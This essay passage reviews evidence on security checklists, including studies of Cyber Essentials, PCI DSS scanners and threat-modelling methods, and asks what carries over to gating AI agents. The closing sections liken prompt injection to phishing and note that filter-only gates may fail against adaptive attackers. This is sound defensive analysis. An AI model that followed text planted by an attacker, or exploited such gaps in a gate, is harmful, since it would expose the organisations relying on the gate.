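DSIT's evaluation wrongly applies the 99% figure to all 200 flaws. The correct figure for the full sample is 96% including partial mitigation, or 65.5% excluding it.

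Of the 61 partially mitigated flaws, 59 depended on an update from the manufacturer. An attacker can still exploit such a flaw until the manufacturer releases the update and the company installs it. The 96% figure therefore fairly describes a company's protection against old flaws, while the 65.5% figure is closer to its protection against an attacker who acts quickly.

Such and colleagues also found that a company with none of the five controls would mitigate none of the 200 flaws. But most of the small firms that answered their survey already had a firewall, and slightly more than half managed their updates. A typical firm would therefore gain less from certification than one starting with no controls. The researchers also assumed that companies would apply the controls almost perfectly, so real protection would probably be weaker than their figures suggest.

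### A test on real incidents

*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested the same controls on 45 real breaches, using reports from a company that manages security for other organisations. For each breach, the researchers drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces the damage back to the events that made it possible. They marked where one of the five controls, or an additional measure such as staff training or monitoring, could have blocked the attacker.

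At the earliest point in each attack, the five controls alone could have stopped 25 of the 45 breaches (56%). Another 19 needed a combination of the five controls and additional measures, and one needed only a measure outside the five. Over the whole course of the attacks, the share was slightly lower: the five controls alone covered 108 (52%) of the 209 steps that some measure could have blocked.

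At the earliest point, the controls alone would have stopped 12 of the 13 breaches in which the attacker exploited a software flaw, but only 1 of the 15 that Badva and colleagues classified as phishing. A firewall or an update can close a technical flaw, but phishing works by persuading a person to give the attacker access.

The researchers already knew how each attack had unfolded when they chose the control that would have stopped it. This probably made the controls look more effective, because an organisation has to apply them without knowing where the next attack will come from. The sample also contains only successful attacks, so it leaves out any that the controls had already prevented.

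### Fewer insurance claims

Supporters of Cyber Essentials now rely mainly on insurance data. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, published in November 2024, Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, reported that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. In a speech the month before, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the minister Feryal Clark presented the same figure as proof that the scheme works.

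The figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with the certificate. Anne W does not give the number of policies or claims behind it, or describe the organisations compared. DSIT quotes an earlier version, an 80% reduction based on claims from 2022. That version compared certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate.

Certified organisations may have been safer to begin with. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported that fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible organisations had a certificate in February 2024. DSIT's evaluators asked certified organisations how fully they would have applied each control without the scheme, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10, though DSIT warns that these may be overestimates. But 35% said they first became certified mainly because government contracts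 required it, so not all of them joined because they were unusually careful.

Differences in insurance may also affect the result. The free policy covers only £25,000 and is limited to organisations with turnover below £20 million. Some certified organisations told the evaluators they already had better cover elsewhere, so they might claim on their other policy instead. An organisation that pays for insurance may also expect to need it more than one that receives it free.

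Suppose a group of uncertified organisations makes 100 claims, and a certified group of the same size makes 8. If the certified group would have made 50 without the certificate, then the certificate prevented 42 of those 50, a reduction of 84%. Existing differences between the groups could explain the whole gap only if the certified group would have been 12.5 times less likely to claim even without the certificate.

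Such a large difference seems unlikely to come from caution alone. The controls could explain much of it, but the certificate scheme may add little if careful organisations would have installed the same controls anyway. Other research supports the controls. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies of security measures and found that reducing what attackers can reach was consistently the most effective, followed by installing updates quickly. Removing an agent's outbound channel is similar to the first measure because it removes a route that an attacker could use.

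### A gate paid for by those it judges

The payment card industry has a much longer checklist, called PCI DSS, with 12 main requirements and 79 more detailed ones. Companies such as Visa and Mastercard require every business that stores or processes card data to follow it. Every three months, an online shop fills in a questionnaire about its own security and pays an outside company to scan its website for flaws. Only large merchants need an on-site audit.

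In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested this gate by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. They ordered scans from six companies and fixed only what each company required for certification. Four of the companies were on the industry's approved list, and two of those four share a row below because they used the same scanning system.

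| Scanning company | On the approved list | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws remaining when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six companies certified the shop while it still had major flaws. For example, none of them noticed that it sent sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 1 advertised its service at $2,995 a year, while Scanner 4 charged $495 for scans on the same system.

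In some of these failures, the companies missed a flaw, and in others they found it but didn't require a fix. All six noticed that anyone on the internet could connect to the shop's database, which should have meant automatic failure, but only two required the researchers to fix it. The number of companies that didn't fully follow the industry's scanning guidelines is six in the abstract but five in the detailed results. The difference may be due to Scanner 2, which required the researchers to fix every flaw it found but still missed some that the guidelines cover.

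Scanner 2 also wrongly flagged the shop's ordinary handling of different currencies as a serious flaw, and the researchers had to change harmless code to obtain the certificate.

The researchers then checked 1,203 real shopping and other payment sites with their own scanner, using only tests that would not disturb a working site. They found at least one violation on 94% of the sites, and 86% had a violation serious enough that the site should have failed certification. The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed their scans, because banks require it, but could not confirm this for each site.

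The 86% includes sites that an attacker could not easily break into. The most common disqualifying violation, on 63% of sites, was a failure to check that scripts loaded from other companies had not changed. To exploit this, an attacker would first have to tamper with one of those scripts. More direct dangers were less common. An unencrypted connection put sensitive information at risk on 14% of sites, and 5% left their database open to connections from the internet.

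Rahaman and colleagues trace part of the problem to incentives. The merchant chooses and pays the scanning company, and wants a certificate so it can keep taking cards. A strict scanner may lose customers frustrated by repeated failures. The bank that receives the report should provide an independent check, but it has too many reports to examine each one closely.

The questionnaire gives merchants even more freedom. Rahaman and colleagues examined the most comprehensive version and found that a scanner could verify only 31 of its 340 questions (9%). The other answers depend on the merchant's honesty and competence. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for a false answer, although a card company may fine a merchant if a breach later reveals that it broke the rules.

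An agent's owner answering a reviewer's questions is in much the same position as the merchant. The reviewer may also be under pressure to be lenient if the company judges their department by how quickly it approves projects.

A company could copy one defence from the payment industry, where a central council approves the scanners, tests them on websites with planted flaws, and removes poor performers from its list. The council told Rahaman and colleagues that it constantly changes the tests so that scanners cannot be tuned to pass them. Such tests measure how often the gate misses a known flaw, a figure that supporters of the three-property test lack.

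### Whether a list helps the reviewer

Even impartial reviewers can miss flaws, and a checklist may not help much. In an online experiment, 150 people reviewed code that contained security flaws. Of these, 71% reported at least three years of professional software development. Asking reviewers to focus on security raised the probability of finding a flaw eightfold. Also giving them a security checklist did not significantly improve on this, even when the researchers had tailored the list to the code and its flaws.

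The study split 150 people between conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit. But the result suggests that much of a checklist's value may come from making someone stop and look. If so, a company might gain almost as much from asking a reviewer to consider how an attacker could misuse an agent as from using a checklist. That would improve the reviewer's judgement but not give the company a fixed rule for refusing a deployment.

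Threat modelling is closer to what an agent's reviewer does, because it examines a system's design instead of its code. A common method is STRIDE, named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (falsely denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Reviewers draw a diagram of the system and use a chart to decide which of the six to consider for each part. In one variant, they consider each interaction between parts instead.

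Studies of this method do not always count the threats that reviewers miss. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) explains that the original experiment counted missed threats, but the replication counted only the correct and incorrect threats that participants reported. The replication could therefore measure precision but not the miss rate.

A threat analysis can have perfect precision and still miss important threats. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes a small industrial comparison in which one team used STRIDE and another used a version of it that directs attention to the most important threats. Neither team reported an incorrect threat, so both had a precision of 100%. But the STRIDE team found only four high-priority threats, while the other team found those four and four more.

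The STRIDE team therefore missed at least half of the known high-priority threats, and both teams may have missed others. The STRIDE team also listed 15 threats too vaguely for anyone to judge. Only one team used each method, so the difference could be due to the people rather than the method, but it is still a reason not to judge a checklist by its precision alone.

Reviewers who work through a list of parts may also overlook what happens between them. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) found that most teams in student projects clearly described the threats to their software, but some planned defences only for individual components and not for threats that arose from interactions. The same mistake could lead a reviewer to approve each agent in a team without noticing how text passes between them.

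### What carries over to agents

The record of Cyber Essentials suggests that a short checklist can work against ordinary attackers, who reuse known methods and move on when they fail. Many attempts to plant instructions are probably of this kind, and they would fail against an agent without an outbound channel, however they were worded. In this respect a three-property test could do better than Cyber Essentials, where much of the protection depends on manufacturers finding flaws and releasing updates.

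But prompt injection is more like phishing than like an unpatched flaw, because the attacker uses a message to mislead whoever reads it. The five controls alone would have stopped very few of the phishing incidents. Access control can limit what a person can reach, but someone who believes the message can still misuse the access their job requires. An agent gate avoids that weakness only if it removes a capability. A gate that only checks whether the developer has installed a filter could fail in the same way.

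The parts of a gate that reviewers can inspect are likely to transfer best to AI agents. Software can check whether an agent may connect only to listed addresses, much as a scanner can check whether a database is open to the internet, but it can't determine whether every sender on a list is trustworthy or whether a company's records contain text from strangers. For those questions, the agent's reviewer has to rely on self-reported answers, as a bank does when it reads a merchant's questionnaire.

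Enforcement can also carry over to AI agents, provided that the person who enforces the rule can refuse approval. The financial company St James's Place required more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. According to the NCSC, it then saw about 80% fewer security incidents. Because certification was required, the result is less likely to be explained by only careful firms taking part. It is still one company's account of a change over time, without a comparison group.

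Enforcement is easier when most applicants can pass. Only 1.1% of applications for Cyber Essentials fail, perhaps because organisations fix problems before they apply. The NCSC has introduced an alternative route for large organisations that have a legitimate reason for not meeting a control. They must show that other measures give the same protection against common attacks. A three-property test would stop nearly all commercial agents, so a company that used one would need a similar route for most of them, and the test provides no way to judge the other measures.

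The evidence is weakest for attackers who adapt. Such and colleagues excluded targeted attacks from their study, and Rahaman and colleagues tested whether scanners could find flaws that did not change during the scan. Neither study measured how well a checklist protects against an attacker who searches for its gaps.
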